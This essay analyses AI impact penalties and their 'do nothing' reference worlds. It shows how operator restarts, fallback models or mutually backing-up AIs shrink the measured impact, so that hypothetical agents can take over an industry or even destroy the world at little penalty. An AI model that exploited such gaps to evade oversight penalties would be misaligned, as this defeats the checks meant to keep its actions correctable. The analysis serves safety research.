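# What "the AI does nothing" means when its operators would notice and react

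## How impact penalties use a world in which the agent does nothing

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. The idea comes from AI safety research, and most work on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that its designers have defined. To compute the penalty, most proposals compare the actual world with an imagined one in which the agent does nothing, which researchers call the baseline or reference world. This imagined world usually includes operators who can restart, replace, correct or stop the agent. They may well react if they find it idle, and the reference world then includes their reaction as well as the agent's inactivity.

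### Why penalise change at all

Designers rarely write a reward that covers everything they care about. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may smash a vase on the way, because nobody included the vase in the reward. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) mention a game-playing agent that learned to die on purpose before it reached a level where points were harder to score.

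When an agent misbehaves, designers ordinarily look at what went wrong and change the reward. As Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, this typically takes several rounds, and there is no guarantee that the last round caught everything. Turner and colleagues treat this process as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent finds and carries out the behaviour that scores best, the designers correct the function, and the next round begins. The aim is for the agent to do well over all the rounds, judged by the reward the designers should have written.

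Their example is a robotic assistant in a factory. If a mistake in the reward sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the mistake and have lost little. But if the mistake leads the robot to break an expensive machine, the machine stays broken however quickly they correct the reward, and the corrected robot can no longer make whatever the machine was for. So correction only helps if the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime. The same damage gets in the way of many different goals (spilled paint is bad for every goal that needs a clean floor), so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet stated it.

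Stuart Armstrong had given much the same reason in an early blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where he wrote that an AI with a small effect on the world "gives us time to correct errors".

Three years after the factory robot, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model the agent starts out knowing only a probability distribution over possible goals, and at some later step a human reveals the true one. If the chance of that happening is the same number p at every step, the best behaviour before the correction is the behaviour that maximises

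R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V\*(s)].

The first expectation is the reward of the present state s, averaged over the candidate goals. The second is the average of what the agent could still achieve from s if it learned the true goal and pursued it perfectly from then on. When p is close to zero, the agent has little reason to do anything but maximize the average reward. The sooner it expects a correction, the more it gains by keeping its options open. The theorem supports the intuition behind impact penalties, but it conveniently assumes that the moment of correction is random and independent of everything the agent has done, so the human in the model would correct an agent that does nothing on the same schedule as one that acts.

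### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, put the general idea into one line:

U = u − μR

The agent maximises U. The lower-case u stands for the task, such as making paperclips or filtering spam. R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact on the world, and the scaling factor μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task.

They require u to have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. Otherwise a powerful agent could outweigh any penalty by making more paperclips. In Armstrong's earlier post, the imaginary paperclip maker gets credit for each of the first thousand clips and none for any after that.

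Suppose, for example, that u is 1 when the agent has made its thousand clips, and that μ is 10. A modest plan that makes the clips in a corner of an open factory has an impact R of 0.02, so U = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A plan that makes them by taking over the steel industry has an R of 0.9, so U = 1 − 9 = −8. Doing nothing makes no clips and, if it counts as no impact, incurs no penalty, so U = 0. The agent therefore picks the modest plan. It will never pick a plan for which μR is above 1, because doing nothing would score higher. This protection depends on doing nothing having little or no penalty.

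One way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the designers might lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might then skip the useful range and make the agent dangerous.

The single letter R conceals two separate decisions, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, were the ones who pulled them apart. Designers have to choose a reference world, and they have to choose a deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference between the actual world and the reference world into a number. At every step the agent then receives

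r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s the actual state of the world, s′ the state of the reference world, d the deviation measure, and β a scaling factor that does the job of μ. Lindner and colleagues found that this form covers most of the proposals in the literature. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, keep the same division and add that the agent also needs a model of the world good enough to predict what follows from its actions.

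Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' own deviation measure, is an example of such a rule. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the reference state and from the actual state. If the state is harder to reach from the actual state, the difference counts as a shortfall, and the penalty is the average shortfall over all states. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so all of those states add to its penalty. The penalty is larger if it breaks a hundred vases. Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, does something similar with a set of auxiliary goals instead of states.

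Both rules take the reference world as given, so a better d will not correct an s′ that poorly describes a world without the agent's influence.

### Four reference worlds

The literature uses four main candidates for s′. In the factory robot example, the operators switched the robot on at eight o'clock and it is now ten.

- The starting-state baseline is the factory as it stood at eight.
- The inaction baseline is the factory as it would stand at ten if the robot had been on since eight and had done nothing in all that time.
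- The stepwise inaction baseline is the factory as it would stand a moment from now if the robot had done everything it actually did until ten and then did nothing.
- The never-switched-on baseline is the factory as it would stand at ten if the signal that starts the robot had failed to arrive at eight.

In formal models, "doing nothing" is an action, the no-op, which the agent can select at any step. Krakovna and colleagues assume that a no-op has the same effect as the agent being off for that step, which makes the inaction baseline the same as the never-switched-on baseline. Outside a model the two can differ, because people can see a robot that stands in an aisle with its lights on. Lindner and colleagues note in passing that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind an agent that never starts, whereas in most later work the agent is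 present but passive.

The stepwise version came last. Turner and colleagues introduced it because the inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. The stepwise version also avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for the same action, and it guarantees that an agent that does nothing at a given step receives no penalty for that step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it for these two reasons.

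It misses slow effects, however. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, the falling vase is part of the history that the actual world and the reference world share, so the agent incurs no penalty for the breakage. The standard repair is a rollout, in which the agent simulates one continuation from the state after its action and one from the state after a no-op, does nothing further in both, and compares the later outcomes. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the agents with a model of their environment looked ahead in this way to the ninth step. This changes the comparison for a robot among people, because one step of imagined inactivity is too short for anybody to notice, while a long rollout leaves people plenty of time to do so.

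Turner and colleagues also state what each baseline assumes about the world. The starting-state baseline suits a world that was already in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline suits a world in which processes already under way will produce good order if left alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes keep readjusting to whatever the agent does, and Turner and colleagues chose it partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. They were considering how people respond to what the agent has done, but people can also respond to the agent having stopped.

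### Why the comparison is with inaction

The starting state looks like the simplest baseline, but it works only when nothing besides the agent changes the world. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent is penalized because the hands of a clock have moved since the start.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test in which a person also acts, set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant on a grid of squares. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry human eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns its reward for reaching a certain square, regardless of what happens to the sushi. It can take a route that leaves the dish alone or an equally long one that knocks the dish off the belt.

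An agent with no impact penalty has no reason to interfere and mostly leaves the dish alone. It scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 means that the agent interferes. Adding a penalty measured against the starting state lowered the score to 0 when the deviation measure was relative reachability or attainable utility. The sushi was uneaten at the start, so the human's meal counts as a loss of options, and the agent can limit the loss by taking the dish away. With the inaction baseline or the stepwise inaction baseline, the score was close to 1. The human eats the sushi in those reference worlds too, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

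The starting-state baseline avoided interference in only one combination, with a cruder measure that checks only whether the agent could get back to the reference state. Krakovna has since attributed this to a quirk of the small restaurant environment, where the agent cannot restore the starting position whatever it does. It therefore receives the maximum penalty in every case and gains nothing by interfering with the sushi.

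Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned the example into a definition in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They remove the task reward and leave only the part of the reward that is meant to prevent side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some course of action then earns more than doing nothing. They tested a reward for keeping future tasks possible, and the agent took the sushi once per episode on average without a reference world and never with one. When a neural network estimated the reward, as it would have to in any larger environment, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05. They also proved that the version with a reference world removes the incentive completely if chance plays no part in the environment.

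Krakovna and colleagues explicitly use inaction to represent what happens by default. That default may contain disasters, but the agent did not cause them, and comparing the actual world with the default excludes them from the agent's measured impact. This is the main argument for measuring impact against inaction, and the sushi experiments are good evidence for it within their limits. An important limit here is that nobody in the restaurant is waiting for the agent to do its job, and the human eats the sushi whether the agent moves or stands still.

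### A signal that can fail

A running agent needs a way to reason about a world in which it never ran. Armstrong and Levinstein provide one by sending the signal that switches the agent on along a wire and through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it does not. The reference world is the agent's estimate of the world given ¬X.

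The gas is needed to give the agent some chance of staying off, because a probability conditional on an event is generally undefined if the event has probability zero. The chance can be as small as the designers like, since a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition was. They can therefore be almost certain of getting a working agent and still have a well-defined comparison. In Armstrong's earlier post, one AI writes the source code for another and sends it down a wire, and the rare event erases the code on the way.

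Next comes the deviation measure. Comparing the two worlds in full detail is useless, since every fully described world either contains a running agent or does not, and so is impossible under one of the two conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein describe worlds coarsely instead, by a long list V of measurable quantities. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they expect to need millions or billions of such entries. Two worlds with the same values throughout count as the same. The list must leave out anything tied too closely to the switch itself. The agent's own electricity consumption would give X away at once; that of the whole country would not, if the agent's share is lost in the noise. The penalty is then

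R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|,

the largest difference, over all possible sets of values V, between the probability of V if the agent is on and its probability if the agent is off. If the agent gives some description of the world a probability of 0.30 with itself running and 0.28 without, that description contributes 0.02, and R is the largest contribution of this kind.

The agent estimates both probabilities in advance, so chaotic effects that it cannot predict add little to the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election because of the meal. The effect is enormous, but the AI could not have foreseen which way the breakfast would sway the vote, so its two estimates barely differ and the penalty stays small.

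The measure can miss large differences between the two futures when many outcomes are possible. With billions of quantities, there are so many possible descriptions that each may have a tiny probability under both conditions. Even the largest difference in probability is then tiny, however much the futures differ as a whole. The measure works best against the danger its inventors worried about most, an agent that forces the world into one particular state, because such an agent concentrates probability on a few descriptions. R is a difference between two probabilities and can never exceed 1, so μ has to be large for the penalty to deter anything.

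A penalty of this kind counts anything that X makes more or less likely, without separating what the agent does from what people do. If the designers behave differently in the two worlds, R includes that difference. It would be surprising if they behaved the same, since in one of them they have built an agent, tried to switch it on and got no response. Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that the designers would probably just try again.

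### Doing nothing outside the toy world

Reference worlds without the agent are still in use, and people are often the most important thing in them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses one for a different purpose, to distinguish an AI that helps from one that does harm. The dividing line is the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent. In a worked example on a grid, people have already brought the world into fairly good shape and, without the agent, keep improving it most of the time. That world has a value of about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from its initial state and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. Nearly half of the reference value therefore depends on the assumption that, without the agent, people carry on as before and don't look for a replacement.

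In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that doing nothing usually has a clear meaning in toy environments, because they come with a no-op, but that it is "not so well defined" in the real world. Part of the difficulty is physical. In an example from her 2018 paper, a no-op at the wheel of a car on a winding road leads to a crash. For a language model, a no-op might mean returning an empty string, which is one of the options Naiff and Goel consider.

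But even a perfectly clear no-op specifies only what the agent does in the reference world, not what the people do. That was enough in the sushi restaurant, because the only human there was indifferent to the agent. A factory robot has operators who switched it on for a reason and expect to see it work, so the size of its penalty also depends on what they do in the world where it stays idle.

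## How operators read idleness and what they do about it

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein expect the designers to try again after a failed start, and add that people are likely to question their probability estimates.

People who have just watched a one-in-a-billion event may conclude that their picture of the world is badly mistaken and start behaving in ways they otherwise never would. Or they may feel a little foolish and press the button again. Either reaction undermines the penalty, which requires an ordinary world that happens to lack an AI.

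The designers are more likely to try again because the gas so rarely blocks the signal. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a billion, and the designers think there is a one in ten thousand chance that somebody left a connector loose. When the AI fails to start, they will think a loose connector is a hundred thousand times more likely to be the cause than the gas, so they will change the connector and try again. The reference world assumes that the gas blocked the first signal, so the connector was fine, but the second signal will almost certainly get through. The never-switched-on baseline then describes a factory in which the robot started late, for example at 8:15 instead of 8:00.

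Armstrong and Levinstein point to possible remedies but leave out the details. They also worry that if the AI works, people might report and discuss the mere fact that it did something, which might influence economic policy or AI development. The AI could then do nothing useful without a large impact. But people would also talk about a much-anticipated AI that failed to start, and that talk is part of the reference world.

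### What "does nothing" leaves open

An agent that is on but passive raises the same problem, because operators may react to it too. Several things have to happen before the agent's idleness changes anything in the world, and the phrase "the agent does nothing" doesn't specify any of them.

A person or an automatic system has to notice that the AI is idle, and how long that takes depends on who is watching and what they watch. The operators then have to decide what the idleness means, though different causes can look exactly alike from the outside. If an AI purchasing agent places no orders on Monday, it may have crashed, refused the task, or finished because the company needs nothing this week. Its goal may also be at fault, for example because the designers set the impact penalty so high that no order is worth making.

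The operators' next step depends largely on which explanation they believe. They will probably restart an agent they think has crashed and leave alone one they think has finished. After a refusal, they might rephrase the request or give it to a different system. If they suspect the goal is wrong, they can correct it and run the agent again, or shut the agent down while they investigate. If the work can't wait, an employee may do it by hand before anyone has found the cause.

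The procedure for tuning the scaling factor μ is an example. Designers who follow it respond to an idle agent by running it again with a weaker penalty. So during tuning, an accurate reference world, in which the agent does nothing, includes a less restrained version of the same agent.

None of this leads to a contradiction in a formal model. The no-op fixes the agent's output, and the model contains a rule for how the world changes from there. Together they determine the reference state, or a probability distribution over reference states if chance plays a part. For the human in the sushi restaurant, the rule is to eat whatever arrives. For real operators, somebody has to write the rule or the agent has to learn it from data. The resulting number is well defined, but it depends on an assumption about the operators that the designers may never have made deliberately.

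### An illustration with supplier contracts

In this invented example, an agent manages a company's 120 supplier contracts and is considering a plan that cancels 40 of them. Its deviation measure is the difference, after one week, between the number of cancellations in the actual world and the number in a reference world where the agent has been idle all week. The measure ignores which contracts are cancelled.

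| What happens in the idle world | Cancellations there | Measured impact of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 0 | 40 |
| Operators restart the agent | 38 | 2 |
| Employees take over purchasing by hand | 10 | 30 |
| Operators halt all purchasing | 120 | 80 |

The plan cancels the same 40 suppliers' contracts in every row. After a restart, the agent makes nearly the same choices as it would have on time, except that two contracts came up for renewal during the delay and are now safe. The employees cancel only the ten worst contracts. In the last row, the operators suspect that something is badly wrong and stop everything, and the agent's 80 points of impact are the 80 contracts that its plan would have left in place.

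Suppose the agent gains 35 points from the plan and loses one for each point of measured impact. The plan then scores −5, 33, 5 and −45 in the four cases, while doing nothing scores 0. So the agent goes ahead only if it expects a restart or a manual takeover. Its decision depends on how it expects its operators to respond if it does nothing, even when it goes ahead with the plan.

Most people who propose a comparison with inaction presumably mean the first row, in which the agent is idle and nobody reacts. This is the quiet reference world. It is the least realistic row for the purchasing agent, since a company is likely to notice when its purchasing department does nothing for a week.

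Usually the agent will be unsure how the operators would react, so the impact it calculates also depends on how it averages over their possible reactions. If it considers the four reactions equally likely, the idle world has 42 cancellations on average, and a plan with 40 has an impact of 2 compared with that average. If the agent instead calculates the impact for each reaction and averages those impacts, the result is 38. Either result could be called the plan's "expected impact".

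The measured impact also depends on the date of the comparison. If the operators don't restart the agent until Wednesday, a comparison on Tuesday gives an impact of 40, and a comparison on Friday may give 2.

### How ordinary software gets restarted

People who run ordinary software routinely deal with silent programs, and they have automated much of the response. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that runs programs in isolated packages called containers. Its operators can add a liveness probe, a small check that Kubernetes repeats for as long as the program runs. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, a liveness probe can catch a program that is running but unable to make progress, and Kubernetes then restarts it.

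By default, Kubernetes repeats the check every 10 seconds, allows one second for a reply, and restarts the program after three failures in a row. A program that freezes therefore has about 20 to 30 seconds before Kubernetes begins the restart, and then normally up to 30 more to shut down cleanly. If an agent is checked this way, any rollout longer than about a minute could include a restart. Operators can add a separate check that gives a program more time to start. In one of Kubernetes' examples, the program has five minutes to start before Kubernetes kills it and, if the operators have allowed restarts, tries again.

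The probe doesn't measure whether the program is doing anything useful. If it works by web request, any reply with a status code from 200 to 399 counts as healthy, so an agent that only answers these requests can stay up indefinitely. Kubernetes also counts a missing probe as a success. A definition of the no-op for an agent on such a system would have to specify whether the agent still answers its health checks. In the reference world, an agent that answers them may run for days without any reaction, while one that doesn't may be replaced by a fresh copy within a minute.

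Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* includes an example program that does almost nothing but sleep. It creates a file, sleeps for 30 seconds, deletes the file and sleeps for ten more minutes. Every five seconds, a probe checks whether the file exists. While it does, Kubernetes treats the program as healthy. Once the file is gone, the probe fails and Kubernetes kills and restarts the program, although it is no more idle than before.

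Restarting a program can do harm, and the Kubernetes documentation advises operators to use liveness probes with caution. If a program fails a probe because it is busy rather than dead, Kubernetes restarts it when demand is highest. Requests fail, and the remaining copies have to take on more work, which can make them fail too. The reaction to one apparently idle program can then have a larger effect than the program itself would have had, as with the halt in the last row of the table.

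### What happens when an AI agent stalls

The makers of AI agents have adopted similar routines. Their published instructions are good evidence of what the software does by default, but much weaker evidence of what people decide for themselves. Most of these instructions cover chat assistants or programming tools rather than agents that run a company's purchasing.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a standard agent for testing language models. The model works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line, until it calls a tool to submit its answer. Sometimes it stops calling tools before submitting. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes this as "typically an oversight", and by default the software sends the model a message asking it to proceed or submit. If the developer has switched off the submission tool, however, the software treats a model that stops calling tools as finished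 and ends the run.

In Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, a second model can make this judgment. Anthropic explains that a user can set a goal, such as making all the tests in a folder pass. Whenever Claude stops, a smaller model checks the conversation and returns a verdict that the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, Claude has to continue, with the smaller model's reason as guidance. If it is met or impossible, the software clears it. If Claude goes several turns in a row without using a tool, the software stops prompting it and returns control to the user.

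The smaller model can't open files or run commands, so it relies entirely on what Claude has put into the conversation. The software will treat two equally idle agents differently if one stopped after writing that all tests passed and the other stopped in the middle of the job. What an agent did before it stopped therefore affects the reaction. This matters for the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the agent always has a history.

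The closest match to a blocked start signal is a request that reaches the model's servers too late or not at all. The agent is then idle because the connection or the server has failed, not because it chose to do nothing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries such requests up to ten times, with growing pauses, before showing the user an error, and it usually displays a waiting notice after 20 seconds without data. An optional setting raises the default number of retries for some temporary errors to 300, according to Anthropic's release notes. Such software responds as Armstrong and Levinstein expected the designers to, but faster and more persistently.

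If the failure comes after Claude has completed a piece of text or a tool call, Claude Code keeps what Claude has finished and continues from there instead of resending the request, which might run the same tool twice. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes a similar arrangement for chat agents, with an optional timer that treats a stalled response as an interruption. The software saves the partial answer and schedules a continuation. If the stall persists, the software stops trying (after six attempts in the example configuration) and shows the user a message that the assistant could not recover.

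The software platform GitHub gives human users much the same advice about its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code for tasks that people assign to it. GitHub says that an agent that seems stuck may start working again by itself. If it doesn't, a session running on GitHub's own automation service will time out after an hour, and the user can then unassign the agent from the task and assign it again.

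Operators sometimes respond to an idle agent by changing something else. On April 2, 2026, Copilot agents hit an internal limit and all their work stopped for an hour. Some new jobs timed out, and others resumed afterward. GitHub traced the overload to a feature it was developing for a different product, automatic code review, and switched that feature off. A reference world with idle Copilot agents would have had to include this change to code review, but a designer thinking only of restarts and shutdowns would probably have left it out.

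Operators also do not always know whether an agent is idle. GitHub (2026) reported that during an outage in August 2026, agents kept working but their output reached users about an hour late, so a busy agent could look stalled. In January, the interface still showed jobs as in progress after they had finished, which GitHub's *Degraded Experience* (2026) attributed to a fault in how the system passed on events. Operators react to the agent's apparent state, so an accurate reference world would need to predict that state as well.

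Sometimes nobody is there to react. Claude Code may need permission to continue on a model that costs extra. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, in a background session it waits five minutes by default for an answer, then ends the turn, leaves a notice, and asks again when the user sends the next message. Until that message arrives, the situation is about as close to a quiet reference world as current practice gets.

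### When a second model takes over

Operators can also give an idle agent's work to another system. In the most prominent recent example of such a handover, however, the original model was blocked rather than idle. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is able to answer these requests, but the classifiers prevent it from doing so. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

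Developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface can have blocked requests passed to another model automatically. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that only a decision by a safety classifier triggers this. If the model is overloaded or the server fails, the developer gets an error and no substitute model. The Fable 5 arrangement is therefore not evidence that operators replace agents that have gone silent.

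In Anthropic's own apps, a setting determines whether another model takes over after a request is blocked or the conversation waits for the user to decide. Automatic switching is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Opus model then answers the blocked request and remains selected for the rest of the conversation, unless the user switches back. With automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

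Operators can also have a model replaced automatically when it fails to respond. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code*, describes a setting that switches to another model when the usual one is overloaded or unavailable. The substitute handles only the current turn, and Claude Code tries the usual model again on the next one. If the purchasing agent's operators had a setting like this, hardly anyone would notice when the usual model didn't respond. A second model with the same instructions and list of suppliers would take its turn, and the number of contracts cancelled in the idle world would depend on how similarly the two models evaluate suppliers.

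## Why restart and replacement make large effects look small

If operators would restart an idle purchasing agent, a plan that cancels 40 supplier contracts can have a measured impact of only 2. This also happens with other tasks and other ways of measuring impact, and a short calculation gives the size of the reduction.

### The size of the reduction

Suppose the signal that should start an agent fails to arrive, and the operators try to get an equivalent agent running instead. They succeed with probability ρ (rho). The second agent does the same job in the same way, so the world ends up with the same probability distribution over outcomes as if the first had run. Call this distribution A. With probability 1 − ρ no agent ever runs, and the world follows the distribution Q of the quiet reference world. The never-switched-on baseline is a mixture of the two:

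P(V|¬X) = ρ · A(V) + (1 − ρ) · Q(V).

For any description V of the world, the agent's impact is the gap between A(V) and this mixture:

A(V) − P(V|¬X) = (1 − ρ) · [A(V) − Q(V)].

Every gap shrinks by the same factor, including the largest one, which is the penalty R that Armstrong and Levinstein use. If R_quiet is the impact measured against the quiet reference world, then

R = (1 − ρ) · R_quiet.

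With ρ = 0.99 and a quiet-world impact of 0.8, the measured impact is 0.008, even though the agent does the same things to the world in both calculations.

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) adds up the gaps over all possible futures instead of taking the largest one, and 1 − ρ factors out of that sum too. It also factors out of a difference between two averages, such as the expected number of cancelled contracts.

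ρ is likely to be close to 1. Suppose each attempt to switch the agent on fails with probability ε = 0.001, independently of the others. If the operators would retry once after the first failure, ρ is 0.999, which cuts an impact of 0.8 to 0.0008. If they would retry twice, ρ is 0.999999.

After one certain retry, R equals ε times the quiet-world impact, so it cannot exceed ε. Designers want a tiny ε, which makes the penalty tiny too. A less reliable switch would distort the measurement less. In Armstrong's 2013 experiment, the start fails half the time. One retry at those odds only halves the measured impact, but ten retries would bring ρ to 0.999 again.

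When the switch is reliable, the measured impact depends more on the operators' persistence than on the hardware. If there is a 10% chance that they give up after the first failure, ρ falls to about 0.9 and the measured impact is 0.08, roughly a hundred times its value when they are certain to retry.

### What a smaller penalty permits

In the earlier paperclip example, μ was 10 and the plan to take over the steel industry had an impact of 0.9. Suppose the modest plan, with an impact of 0.02, can make only 900 of the thousand clips, so its task reward is 0.9 instead of 1. Against the quiet reference world, the modest plan scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the takeover scores 1 − 9 = −8. If a copy of the agent would run with probability 0.99 and choose the same plan, the scores become 0.898 and 0.91, so the agent takes over the steel industry to make 100 more paperclips.

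R cannot exceed 1 − ρ here, so the penalty μR cannot exceed 0.1. The AI will therefore choose a plan that adds more than 0.1 to the task reward over doing nothing, whatever else the plan does.

Restarts also undermine Armstrong's reply to a reader in the discussion below *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. The reader suggested that an AI might make its paperclip and then quietly take over the universe, so that nobody would find out and react. Armstrong answered that a discreet takeover would be penalized as heavily as a blatant one, because the AI itself can tell a world it has taken over from one it hasn't. That is right if, as he assumed, nothing happens in the reference world. But if operators there start a second AI that also takes over, the two worlds match even in the first AI's own estimate.

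The same post describes a safeguard against an AI that is cleverer than its designers expected. Such an AI can foresee more of its own effects, so it calculates a larger penalty and is more likely to do nothing. But if the reference world includes a restart, the AI can also foresee a copy of itself having those effects there, so most of the extra penalty disappears.

### When the replacement is late or different

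The calculation assumes that the second agent behaves like the first and that the delay makes no difference. If the replacement leads to a different distribution B, the gap for each description has two parts:

A(V) − P(V|¬X) = (1 − ρ) · [A(V) − Q(V)] + ρ · [A(V) − B(V)].

Suppose ρ is 0.99, the quiet-world impact is 0.8, and the largest gap between A and B is 0.05. The measured impact is then between 0.04 and 0.06. That is several times larger than 0.008, but most of it comes from the small disagreement between the two agents and very little from the change both would make. An agent is penalized for differing from its replacement, whether it is more careful or less careful.

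A restart can hide an agent's impact from a measure that compares distributions of outcomes, even if the two agents don't produce the same outcome every time. Two runs of a language model seldom produce the same text, for example, but they can still have the same distribution. A measure that compares one simulated future with another would register the difference between the runs, so a restart would hide less of the agent's impact.

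As with the supplier contracts, a comparison made before the restart shows the full impact. The result of a later comparison depends on whether the agent had to act at a particular time. If an agent buys a building at an auction that closes at noon, a replacement that starts at 12:15 is too late to buy it, so the purchase still counts in full. But a plan to take over an industry works about as well at 12:15 as at noon, so the replacement could carry it out too, and a later comparison would show little impact. Large, lasting changes are often like this, and they are the ones designers most want to penalize.

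### Can a larger μ make up for it?

If a replacement divides every impact by 100, designers can in principle compensate by multiplying μ by 100. In the paperclip example, setting ρ = 0.99 and μ = 1,000 gives exactly the same penalties as using the quiet reference world with μ = 10.

The correction is 1/(1 − ρ), so when ρ is close to 1, a small error in ρ changes it greatly. Few organizations could say whether they would restart a failed system 99% or 99.99% of the time. Suppose the designers set μ to 1,000 because they assume ρ is 0.99. If ρ is really 0.9999, the penalty is as weak as if they had chosen a μ of 0.1 with a quiet reference world, and the takeover again scores highest. If ρ is really 0.9, even the modest plan has a penalty of 2, which is more than the agent can earn, so the agent does nothing.

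Designers who lower μ until the agent does something useful don't need to know ρ, because the value they settle on already corrects for it. But that value is right only for the conditions during tuning. Suppose they tune the agent in a laboratory where nine failures in ten lead to a restart, and a company then runs it with automatic restarts that work 99.9% of the time. The penalty becomes a hundred times weaker even though μ has not changed.

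A larger μ also increases the penalty for differences that the restart doesn't hide. If the delay alone changes the probability of some description by 0.01, the penalty is 0.1 when μ is 10. When μ is 1,000, the penalty is 10, and the agent does nothing because its reward can be at most 1. If a replacement is certain and does exactly the same things as the agent, R is zero for every plan, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of μ.

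Even with a quiet reference world, μ is hard to set. The reader who suggested the secret takeover also pointed out that a stronger penalty makes a takeover less attractive but may rule out the paperclip too, while a weaker one may allow both. Restarts make this harder because the designers no longer know how strong their penalty is.

### Two AIs that back each other up

The reduction can occur even when nothing fails. Armstrong was the first to notice this, in a case where two AIs have the same task. They normally divide the work, but if one stops, the other takes over all of it. If either AI did nothing, the result would therefore be almost the same, so each counts its own impact as almost nothing, even though together they may change the world a great deal.

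Suppose two AIs together have an impact of 0.8 compared with a world in which neither runs, and each would successfully take over 99% of the time if the other stopped. Each AI then calculates its own impact as 0.008. The two figures add up to 0.016, one fiftieth of what the AIs do together. A company creates a one-sided version of this arrangement when it sets up a fallback model for its agent, and an agent might also build a backup for itself.

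Armstrong and Levinstein mention the more general danger that a series of AIs could together have a large impact even if no single AI does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch for one particular issue and would prefer a proof that no other issues remain.

They also describe a way to exploit the gap between individual and joint impact. Suppose a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate for aiming it, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In a world without Bob, the laser misses no matter what Alice does, so she can give the right coordinate and still count as having a low impact. The same is true of Bob, and with both coordinates the laser can deflect the asteroid.

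Assuming that the other AI is off has opposite effects in the shared task and with the laser. In the shared task, which needs only one AI, the assumption would bring each AI's measured impact back up to 0.8. With the laser, which needs both AIs, it reduces both measured impacts to almost nothing. That is welcome if the AIs are deflecting an asteroid, but it would also make each half of a dangerous plan look harmless.

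In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had once suggested that committing to run a million different experiments might reduce the social impact of any single run. It probably would, since one more experiment among a million would attract little attention. But the million experiments together could still transform society. The post treats the world in which one AI's code gets erased as safe, and under such a commitment that world would contain 999,999 other AIs.

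### When every successor follows the same rule

After a failure, operators may prefer to try a different AI instead of the same one again. Even if the replacement has the same kind of impact penalty, the penalty might not keep it harmless, for the following reason.

1. If one AI fails to start, the operators start another, and they go on until one works.
2. Each AI measures its impact against the world in which it never ran.
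3. Suppose that every one of these AIs would destroy the world if it ran.
4. Then the reference world for each AI contains a successor that destroys the world.
5. If one destroyed world looks much like another, destroying the world has hardly any measured impact for any of them.

The argument works for any behaviour that the AIs share, good or bad. The outcome is an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, because no AI can reduce its penalty by changing its behaviour alone. The table shows the measured impact of one AI when ρ is 0.99 and a catastrophe has a quiet-world impact of 0.9. For simplicity, we assume that a harmless AI leaves the world exactly as it would be if nobody ran an AI.

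| | Successors are harmless | Successors are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| This AI is harmless | 0 | 0.891 |
| This AI is catastrophic | 0.9 | 0.009 |

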